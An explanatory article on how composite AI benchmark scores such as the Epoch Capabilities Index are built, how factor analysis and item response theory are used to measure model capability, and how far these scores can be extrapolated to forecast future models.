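# Do composite benchmark scores predict the capabilities of future AI models?

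## What is a benchmark composite, and what does extrapolating one mean?

A benchmark composite is a single number that summarises how well an AI model does on many tests. Research groups, companies and government agencies publish composites for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Many of them also plot these numbers against release date and extend a line through the points to forecast the scores of models that nobody has built yet. The usefulness of the forecast depends on what the number measures and whether it would measure the same thing in a different kind of model.

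### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. In SWE-bench Verified, the model has to fix real bugs in open-source software.

Scores like these distinguish between models only in the middle of their range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, while a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. A benchmark is saturated when most models score near the ceiling, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

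A saturated benchmark can make models with different capabilities look nearly equal. In results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% on problems from a university-run mathematics contest, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 93%. On PortBench, a non-public test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, the same two models scored 78% and 41%.

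Single benchmarks are least suited to measuring long trends, because none covers the full range of ability from the earliest GPT models to current ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. Testers also rarely run every model on every benchmark, so two models may have no benchmark in common. Combining benchmarks is a way around both problems.

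### Averages and factors

The simplest composite is a weighted average. The testing company Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index this way. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for a quarter of the index. People chose those weights, and computing the average doesn't require a theory of why scores on different tests rise together.

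The alternative is to infer a hidden quantity from the way scores rise and fall together. Take four invented models and three invented benchmarks:

| | Science questions | Coding tasks | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Model B | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Model C | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model D | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Every pair of columns correlates positively (0.91 for science and coding, 0.60 for science and puzzles, and 0.63 for coding and puzzles). Psychologists, who first found this pattern in human test scores, call it a positive manifold. Without something like it, a single number would be a poor summary, because a high score on one test wouldn't help predict scores on the others.

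A latent factor is an unobserved quantity that would account for the pattern. In the linear factor model, which Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, set out for AI evaluation, each score is a sum of two parts:

score = loading × factor + a remainder specific to that test

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. If there is only one factor and all scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so the three correlations above determine the three loadings: 0.94 for science, 0.98 for coding and 0.64 for puzzles. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 41% for the puzzles. The other 59% is specific to the puzzles and may come from a special skill or from noise.

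Factor analysis separates shared variance from specific variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) is similar, but it finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible, including noise. In the invented table, the first component captures 81% of the variance, while the factor accounts for 75%. The puzzle scores correlate at 0.81 with the component, well above their loading of 0.64 on the factor, because the component is partly made up of those scores.

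The difference shows in models B and C, because B is better at puzzles and C is better at everything else. PCA puts C ahead by about 6% of the distance between A and D. Factor analysis gives the puzzles little weight, so C's lead grows to about 30% of that distance. Four models are far too few for a real estimate, but the same choice of method arises with hundreds.

A well-fitting factor also need not correspond to a single thing inside the models. Truong and Koyejo contrast two views. In the latent-variable view, a common capability causes good scores across tests. In the network view, distinct skills reinforce one another, and the factor only summarizes them. Both can produce a positive manifold, in which scores on all the tests are positively correlated. The number of factors is also an open question. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single scale with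 four, including one for scientific knowledge and one for agentic work (tasks in which a model acts over many steps).

### Item response theory

Factor models of this linear kind have trouble with floors and ceilings, since a score cannot pass 0% or 100% however far the factor moves. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, deals with that by placing test-takers and test items on one scale and linking them with an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty δ is

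P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%.

CAISI applies this model by treating AI models as the students and individual benchmark tasks as the exam questions. It reports ability in points, with every 400 additional points multiplying the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, scores 800. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance.

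The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses whole benchmark scores and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which determines how quickly the expected score rises with the index. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, but raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 index points on one and about 13 on the other.

Because items and test-takers share a scale, the test-takers don't all have to take the same tests. In the invented table, the 50% mark on science falls between models B and C, the mark on coding falls between C and D, and the mark on puzzles is somewhere above D. A fifth model with only a puzzle score could still be placed on the scale, though imprecisely. In a similar case, the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) derives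 the Chinese model's overall cyber score from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and for that reason gives it a wider confidence interval than any other model's.

### Who relies on composites

Epoch built its index to track progress for longer than any single benchmark stays useful. In mid-2026, the index combined 41 benchmarks. Artificial Analysis serves people who are comparing models. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes further composites for single fields such as law or healthcare, which weight each capability by how often it comes up in that field's work.

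CAISI uses composites to judge how far Chinese models trail American ones. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but that estimate depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model appeared to match American models about two months old. On CAISI's suite, which was chosen in advance and includes non-public tests, it performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old. The gap also varies by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 as comparable to GPT-5.2 overall and to the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

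Anthropic uses a composite to help make a safety decision. Its risk policy sets a threshold at "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress caused by the automation of AI research, and the company watches for this partly with its own version of Epoch's index. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the model a score of 162, which is above the long-run trend line but on the path that Anthropic's recent models were already following. Anthropic concluded that the index showed no sign of further acceleration, and internal measures of research speed, many of them unpublished, supported the same judgement. The 95% interval for the score runs from 158 to 169, much wider than the one-point gap between this model and Anthropic's previous best.

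### The chain behind a forecast

Forecasting what a future model will do means first predicting the factor's value from a date or from the amount of computation used in training, then using that value to predict the model's score on a particular task.

Epoch estimates the index from benchmark scores alone, without dates or computing budgets, so fitting a trend over time is a separate step. Ho and colleagues fitted one in late 2025. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best available score had been rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Three more years at that pace would bring the best score to about 4.4 in October 2028.

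The figure 4.4 has no clear meaning on its own, so the researchers used the second link to convert it into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes at a given success rate. The result was 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval for the yearly trend was fairly narrow, but the interval for the time horizon, which is what a reader would want to know, spans more than a factor of ten.

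A forecaster can also extrapolate capability from training computation instead of the date. Ho and colleagues write capability as *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training computation, *k* is the gain from scaling it up, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a constant training recipe, and used it to work out how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Their central estimate was a sixfold reduction per year, but estimates from the three families ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold. A forecaster who knew how much computation next year's models would use would still have to estimate how good their algorithms would be.

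The first link breaks when whatever drives the trend changes. Growth in computation may slow, or AI systems may speed up AI research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports one such change, a 90% acceleration in the index that it dates to April 2024. That is roughly when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A change like this makes the predicted dates wrong but can leave the scale intact, so a value of 4.4 would come sooner but still mean the same thing.

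Epoch AI treats its index's scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. But the conversion to time horizons is exponential, and *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues from this that the steady line of the index and the steep curve of time horizons show the same trend with a transformed axis, and that neither really measures capability. This is a fair objection to reading "steady progress" off the chart. It matters less for forecasting particular scores, because the second link converts the units back into something observable.

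The second link has weaknesses too. A model can reach the predicted factor value but miss the predicted score because its strengths are uneven. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images, and Google's Gemini models scored higher. Scores on new, very hard benchmarks are also difficult to predict, because almost every model so far scores near zero and researchers have to guess where the curve will start to climb. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are, which would make its forecasts too pessimistic. For a single benchmark on which models' differing strengths matter, they suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own past scores may work better than using the composite.

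When a forecast is wrong, we can find out which link failed. If the new model's factor value was on trend but its score was not, the second link failed.

### Four kinds of extrapolation

The second link assumes that a factor fitted on current models keeps its meaning in models not used in the fit. This assumption is a version of what test theorists call measurement invariance, and whether it holds is the central question about using composites to forecast. The answer may vary from case to case, because future models can differ from current ones in several ways.

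Future models may be stronger than the ones used to fit the curves. The curves then have to hold beyond the range of the data, where the easier benchmarks are saturated and a few hard ones determine the scale. Researchers can test this now by fitting the factor on small models and predicting the scores of large ones that already exist.

Extrapolating to later models is different from extrapolating to stronger ones, because a later model isn't necessarily stronger. GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI released with GPT-5 in August 2025, scores about 139 on Epoch's scale, where GPT-5 is fixed at 150. Over time, test questions end up in training data and developers have longer to optimise for popular benchmarks, so the same index value could reflect less real ability than it once did.

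A change in training method can alter which tasks a model does well, even when its release date and overall strength stay the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that tasks with easily checked answers are natural targets for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct results, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. In that case, a composite made mostly of checkable tasks would rise faster than ability in general.

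Finally, a composite may be used to predict how familiar models will perform on new tasks. A composite of exam questions and coding problems might or might not predict how well a model runs a month-long project. Ho and colleagues tested one such prediction by fitting their conversion to time horizons on about 60% of the available models and checking it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. This is encouraging for predictions about new tasks, but it has little bearing on the other three cases because the models used for fitting and checking came from the same period.

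Forecasts usually involve several of these at once. Every model that raised the top of Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so these models were newer, stronger and trained differently from earlier ones. The success or failure of a forecast for them cannot be attributed to any one of those three changes. To separate the effects, researchers need comparisons that vary one change and hold the others fixed, for example between a reasoning model and an older kind of model with the same index value.

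## How is the Epoch Capabilities Index calculated?

Epoch AI starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of the cells are empty. In the version that Ho and colleagues published in November 2025, the table covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and 1,324 of its 6,802 cells were filled. The index is the set of model values that best reproduces the filled cells, given one assumption about how a score depends on capability.

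### The equation

Epoch AI writes that assumption as a single formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here C_m is the capability of model m, which Epoch publishes as the index. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, meaning the capability at which the expected score is 50%, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve used in the Rasch model, and the formula adds only the slope to that model.

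The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them within a narrow range of capability, so the curve is steep. A benchmark that mixes easy tasks with very hard ones has a shallower curve.

Each model has a single C_m, which is used for every benchmark. If a model is better at mathematics than at coding, the formula can't represent that difference, so it becomes error. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. They chose the simplest formula to see whether it would give sensible results.

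### Fixing the scale

Capability (C) and difficulty (D) affect predicted scores only through the gap between them, so adding 100 to every C and D changes no predicted score. Neither does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Benchmark scores can show that GPT-5 is further above GPT-4 than GPT-4 is above Claude 2, but whether GPT-5 is placed at 2.65 or 150 depends on the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature.

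Ho and colleagues set their scale using a benchmark. They gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models score 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, a difference of 0.84, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 points on the index. GPT-4's score of 1.60 therefore converts to 125, close to the 125.7 in an early table from Epoch AI. OpenAI's o3 converts to about 147, but the table lists it at 144, probably because the two fits used different data.

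The anchors are specific versions of these models. In the same table, the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and the October release scores 133.6.

Epoch AI fixes both anchors at exact values, so neither has an error margin, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. In Epoch AI's data on record-setting models, GPT-5 Pro scores 150.3 with an interval 3.6 points wide, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 with an interval 5.9 points wide. GPT-5.5 Pro's greater distance from the anchors can explain some of the difference in width, because the gap between the anchors is itself an estimate. If noisy scores made that estimate 5% too large, a model that should score 140 would be off by only half a point, but one that should score 190 would get 187.

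A model's value can also change even if nobody retests it, because Epoch fits all the values together and new results for one model slightly shift the others. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the anchors may change too.

### The data

The index has grown since the paper, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, none released before 2023. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests, it uses developers' reported scores. Developers may publish only flattering results, so Epoch AI relies on its own runs and the independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are flattering, to limit that bias.

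The index covers some domains more thoroughly than others. Its general pool of benchmarks contains so few cybersecurity tests that Epoch adds 34 more to calculate a separate cyber index, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The pool now also includes the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, so these are no longer a fully independent check on the index.

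Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts the raw scores in three ways:

- It sets the score expected from guessing to zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%.
- It corrects for known errors in a benchmark. The first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 had an error rate of 43%, so the highest possible score was 57%, and a raw score of 40% becomes 70%.
- It takes a model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as the amount of thinking allowed. The index thus describes the upper end of what a model can do. Taking the best of several noisy results also tends to favour models that testers have run in more settings.

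### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed scores. They had to estimate 253 values (179 capabilities, plus a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, minus the two values that fix the scale), and their table contained about five scores for each one.

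They also added a penalty for large values. Without one, a model with 100% on every test it took would have a best-fitting capability of infinity. Epoch AI writes out the quantity to minimise as

Σ (predicted − observed)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × (Σ α_b² + Σ D_b² + Σ C_m²)

where M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. For a table the size of Ho and colleagues', the multiplier in front of the penalty would be about 0.0004. At that size, it matters mainly when the scores leave a value almost undetermined.

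Least squares treats every miss of five percentage points alike. But a model that scores 45% where the formula predicts 50% may just have been unlucky, while a model that scores 93% where the formula predicts 98% has failed more than three times as many tasks as expected. The current version of the index takes account of this. Epoch AI assumes that observed scores follow a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to the range between 0 and 1, with a spread that shrinks towards both ends:

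standard deviation = 2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise level, the standard deviation when the expected score is 50%. (σ_b is a number, unrelated to the function σ above.) If σ_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, but only 2.8 points at 98%. A five-point miss is therefore half a standard deviation at 50% and nearly two at 98%.

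The current fit is Bayesian, so it produces thousands of plausible combinations of values rather than one best value for each quantity. Epoch publishes the mean for each model and a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The interval includes uncertainty about the values in the formula, but it is calculated assuming the formula itself is correct. If capability isn't one-dimensional, the true uncertainty about a model's next score is larger.

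| | Ho and colleagues | Current version, from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | 264 models, 59 benchmarks |
| Fitting method | Least squares with a penalty | Bayesian, with a beta distribution for scores |
| Scale fixed by | WinoGrande (difficulty 0, slope 1) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150 |
| Models included | Those with at least four scores | Those with at least four scores between 10% and 90% |
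| Error margin | How far a value can move before the fitting error grows by 5% | 90% credible interval |

The rule for including models has become stricter because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about how capable a model is. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. Very strong models are harder to include because they need four benchmarks on which they don't already score near 100%.

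### A worked example

Epoch AI's two example benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, in which models solve unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

Take a model at 150, the level of GPT-5. It is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both benchmarks. For WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, and σ(0.37) is 59%. For ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, and σ(0.97) is 72%. The same calculation for a weaker and a much stronger model gives:

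| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 24% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

(Epoch's own table has 25% for ARC-AGI at 140, because the published slopes are rounded.)

Between index values of 140 and 150, ARC-AGI separates models better than WeirdML, because the expected score triples on ARC-AGI and rises by only half on WeirdML. At higher index values, WeirdML separates models better. An ARC-AGI score of 97% corresponds to an index value of 162 and a score of 99.8% to 175, so a difference of less than three percentage points in score corresponds to 13 points on the index. That is slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which came out ten months later.

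Noise makes such small differences in score hard to interpret. To see how precisely one score locates a model, divide the standard deviation of the score by the steepness of the curve at that point. The result is roughly

uncertainty in C = 2σ_b / (α_b √(μ(1 − μ)))

Suppose both benchmarks have a noise level of 0.1, the central value in Epoch's prior assumptions. For a model at 145.4, an ARC-AGI score is then accurate to about 2 index points and a WeirdML score to about 5. For a model at 174, ARC-AGI is accurate to about 19 points and WeirdML to about 9.

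These numbers also determine how much each benchmark counts, because a precise measurement has more influence on the fit than an imprecise one. Nobody sets the weights by hand. If these were the only two benchmarks, ARC-AGI would provide 87% of the information about a model at 145.4, but only 17% about a model at 174. What the index measures therefore changes as models improve, even though the formula and the list of benchmarks stay the same.

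Neither expected score at 174 is between 10% and 90%, so neither would count towards the four scores a model needs to enter the index. Placing a model at 174 requires harder benchmarks.

### How well the formula fits

Ho and colleagues checked the fit by comparing each observed score with the formula's prediction for that model and benchmark. They report R², the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the predictions account for. R² averages 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

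This is a good result for a formula that describes each model with one number, but the errors can still be sizeable. With an R² of 0.71, the typical error is a little over half the standard deviation of the scores. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the typical error is about 13 points at an R² of 0.71 and about 11 points at an R² of 0.81.

The wide range of models also helps raise the R², because the table includes everything from small 2023 models to GPT-5, and almost any sensible measure would separate those. The ten best models in the paper are all within about 0.2 units of one another, or 5 points on the public scale. A high R² across the whole table does not show that the formula can predict which of those ten will do best on a given test. Some of the formula's errors follow a pattern that one Epoch researcher has nicknamed "Claudiness" because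 it is common among Anthropic's Claude models.

For forecasting, the main limitation is that the researchers estimated each model's capability partly from the same scores they then compared with the formula's predictions. The R² values show that one number can summarise existing results fairly well, but a test of prediction would have to leave some scores out of the fit.

### Weak points at the top of the scale

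A forecast depends most on the strongest models and the hardest benchmarks, which have the least data. Ho and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is overestimated. This error would come from having most of the scores on those benchmarks at the flat bottom of the curve.

The flat part is a problem because benchmarks of very different difficulty can produce similar low scores. Suppose that a model at 150 scores 2% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is about 169 if it is as steep as ARC-AGI, but about 199 if it is as shallow as WeirdML. Testing a weaker model would help little. A model at 145 should score 0.7% in the steep case and 1.3% in the shallow one, which is the difference between one and two correct answers on a 150-question test. The 30-point difference in difficulty would become clear only when stronger models started to solve the tasks. The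 Bayesian version can express this ambiguity as a wide interval, but it can't remove it.

Epoch's correction works only for known errors in a benchmark, and undetected errors can distort capability estimates at the top of the curve. If 3% of ARC-AGI's answer key were wrong, a model that made no mistakes would score 97%, and the curve would place it at 162 no matter how capable it was.

A benchmark's weight also depends on whether Epoch enters its questions as one benchmark or several. The index uses one overall score per benchmark, whether the benchmark has 50 questions or 16,000. Ho and colleagues point out that if Epoch split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered both, that benchmark would have about twice the influence, although the models' answers would be the same. Epoch AI currently does something similar with FrontierMath, listing Tiers 1 to 3 and Tier 4 as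 separate entries, so a model can receive two scores from one family of mathematics problems. Related benchmarks may also share quirks that favour the same models. Treating their scores as separate evidence would make the intervals too narrow.

Finally, testers run models in different ways, and a score can depend on the prompt, the software that lets a model use tools, and how long the model may think. In the early table from Epoch AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 36% on a set of competition mathematics problems without extended thinking and 78% with it, and its index value rises from 138.1 to 142.5. Outside leaderboards often use different software for different models, so part of the difference between two models' scores may come from how they were tested.

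CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that its developer recommends. A drop in score has a larger effect on the implied capability when the score is near the ceiling. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a fall from 98% to 93% lowers the implied capability by about 6 index points, compared with about 1 point for a fall of the same size around 50%.

### Two other ways to build a composite

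A simple weighted average avoids some of these problems. Artificial Analysis runs every model itself under the same conditions, and its index needs no estimates of difficulty or slope. The company publishes its weights and keeps them fixed within each version. A test of scientific work on a computer terminal counts for 15%, so a gain of ten percentage points on it always adds 1.5 points to the index, whether the model went from 20% to 30% or from 85% to 95%. In Epoch's formula, the second improvement requires more than twice as large a gain in capability as the first.

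The disadvantage appears when the tests change. In August 2026, version 4.1.1 of the index from Artificial Analysis had nine evaluations. By November, version 5.0.1 also had nine, but only four continued earlier ones, mostly in revised or harder forms, and GPQA Diamond was among those dropped. Claude Opus 5 led the older version with a score of 63, but finding its score on the newer version requires running it on the new tests. Scores also rose slightly when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that mark answers, although the rankings stayed largely the same. Epoch's method can add new benchmarks as long as enough models have been tested on both old and new ones.

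CAISI builds its scale from individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It gives every task the same slope, so a benchmark's overall curve depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. This method lets CAISI estimate a benchmark score from a subset of the tasks, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 32% on a benchmark of 285 hacking challenges.

CAISI gives equal weight to five subject areas and to each benchmark within an area. Splitting a coding benchmark in two would therefore not increase the influence of coding as a whole. CAISI also keeps the software and computing budget consistent across its tests. This is easier on a small scale, and its overall index covered 35 models and 15 benchmarks in July 2026, far fewer than Epoch's.

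Saturation also affects this scale. Mathematics receives a fifth of the weight, but GPT-5.5 scores 96% or more on all three mathematics tests, so they would do little to separate it from a stronger model. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard tools for estimating from task-level data come from human testing, whereas AI evaluations typically have fewer test-takers and far more questions. The models may also cluster at similar levels of capability instead of spreading evenly along the scale, which leaves few models for estimating question difficulty in some ranges.

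## Do current models differ mainly along one dimension?

Epoch's formula gives each model a single number, which works well only if models differ mostly in one way. Researchers check this by counting the dimensions (factors or components) needed to reproduce a table of benchmark scores. Their counts range from one to eight. In nearly all the studies, researchers found one large dimension, but they disagree about how many smaller ones are real.

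### Early counts

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from the HELM test suite. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56. Two of the three methods used to choose the number of factors gave three, and the other gave three or four. The researchers chose three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variance. These were comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which is skill at predicting the next word of a text.

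The three factors correlated with one another, but training could affect them differently. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few language models, and all the language models predate GPT-4.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates and kept 591, with scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human ability.

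A one-factor model still did not fit well enough. It reached 0.81 on a fit index where Ilić and Gignac required at least 0.95. The model they accepted has a general factor, which accounts for 66% of the variance, and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading tests.

### Newer evidence

Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks from Epoch's own collection. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities, the correlation between categories should be much lower than the correlation within them.

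Some of these correlations rest on very little data, because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind its index, reported in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component captures about half of the variance, and the benchmarks that dominate it all have positive weights of similar size. The second component has positive weights for agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights for some vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that score highest on this "Claudiness" component are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last.

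Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a stronger first dimension. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond.

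By contrast, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors include long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. When the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, all eight reappeared in nearly the same form.

These studies looked for dimensions without specifying them in advance. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, instead specified six possible structures and tested which best explained how more than 4,000 open models answered individual questions from six benchmarks. They preferred a structure in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark.

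Two comparisons support that choice. A structure with one factor per benchmark and no general factor predicted held-out answers as well as the preferred structure, but explained the correlations between questions less well. A structure with only a general factor explained the correlations almost as well as the preferred structure, but predicted answers less well. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it would assign the correct one a higher probability 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the preferred structure.

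| Study | Data | How the researchers chose the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Three methods that weigh fit against simplicity | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then checks of fit | A general factor and one narrower factor |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores, benchmarks from 2023 on | Parallel analysis | One large component and a borderline second |
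| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Kaiser rule and a variance threshold | Eight factors |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 models, 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six structures | A general factor and six benchmark-specific factors |

### Rules for counting

A table with ten benchmarks and more than ten models always has ten principal components, so researchers need a rule for which ones to keep. The usual rules rely on eigenvalues. If the scores for each benchmark are standardized, each benchmark contributes one unit of variance, and a component's eigenvalue is the number of units it captures. An eigenvalue of 3 means the component captures as much variance as three benchmarks contribute.

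The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component captures more variance than a single benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies this rule to 19 models and five benchmarks and keeps one component. The rule can also keep components that are only noise, because some columns of a finite table will correlate by chance. A table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, the size of Maimon and colleagues' table, would have about 18 components with eigenvalues above 1.

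Parallel analysis sets the bar by measuring what noise can do:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real table and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Make a random table with the same number of models and benchmarks. One way is to shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models, which leaves the scores intact but destroys any link between benchmarks.
3. Calculate and sort the eigenvalues of the random table.
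4. Repeat the last two steps hundreds of times. Record a high value, often the 95th percentile, for the largest random eigenvalue, then for the second largest, and so on.
5. Compare the real eigenvalues with these thresholds in order, and stop at the first one that fails to exceed its threshold.

Haznitrama and colleagues' table covers 156 models and ten benchmarks. In a table of that size, noise alone would give a largest eigenvalue of about 1.5 and a second of about 1.3. Their loadings imply that the first eigenvalue in the real data is at least 7.5 out of a total of 10, which leaves at most 2.5 for the other nine components. A second component would need more than half of that remainder to exceed the 1.3 expected from noise.

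Maimon and colleagues arrived at eight factors by using the Kaiser rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and requiring the factors to explain 85% of the variance. Parallel analysis would probably have kept fewer, because the eighth component of a table that size would need an eigenvalue of about 1.9. Some of the eight factors are also weak. No task has a loading above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgement, so that factor explains at most 14% of the variance in any one task.

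Parallel analysis is not conclusive either. Ilić and Gignac cite an estimate that it gives the wrong number of dimensions in about a quarter of cases, and they overrode its result in their own study. It can also keep more than one dimension when the first is very large, because even a small dimension stands out from noise in a big enough sample. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components pass the test. For someone using a composite, the share of variance outside the first dimension matters more than the number of dimensions that share is spread across.

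### The effect of tests, models and gaps

A factor can appear only if the table includes tests of it. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor partly because HELM has several tests that score next-word prediction directly. Today's composites leave such tests out, so they can't reveal this factor. In Ilić and Gignac's study, by contrast, nine of the 12 tests use questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlate with one another at 0.98 or more. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor.

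Standard benchmarks can miss some differences between models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology, and the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. But for one test, in which models complete patterns of shapes shown as images, the correlation was only 0.09. GPT-5 solved 28% of these puzzles, while the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49%. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that including more tests of this kind would weaken the single factor.

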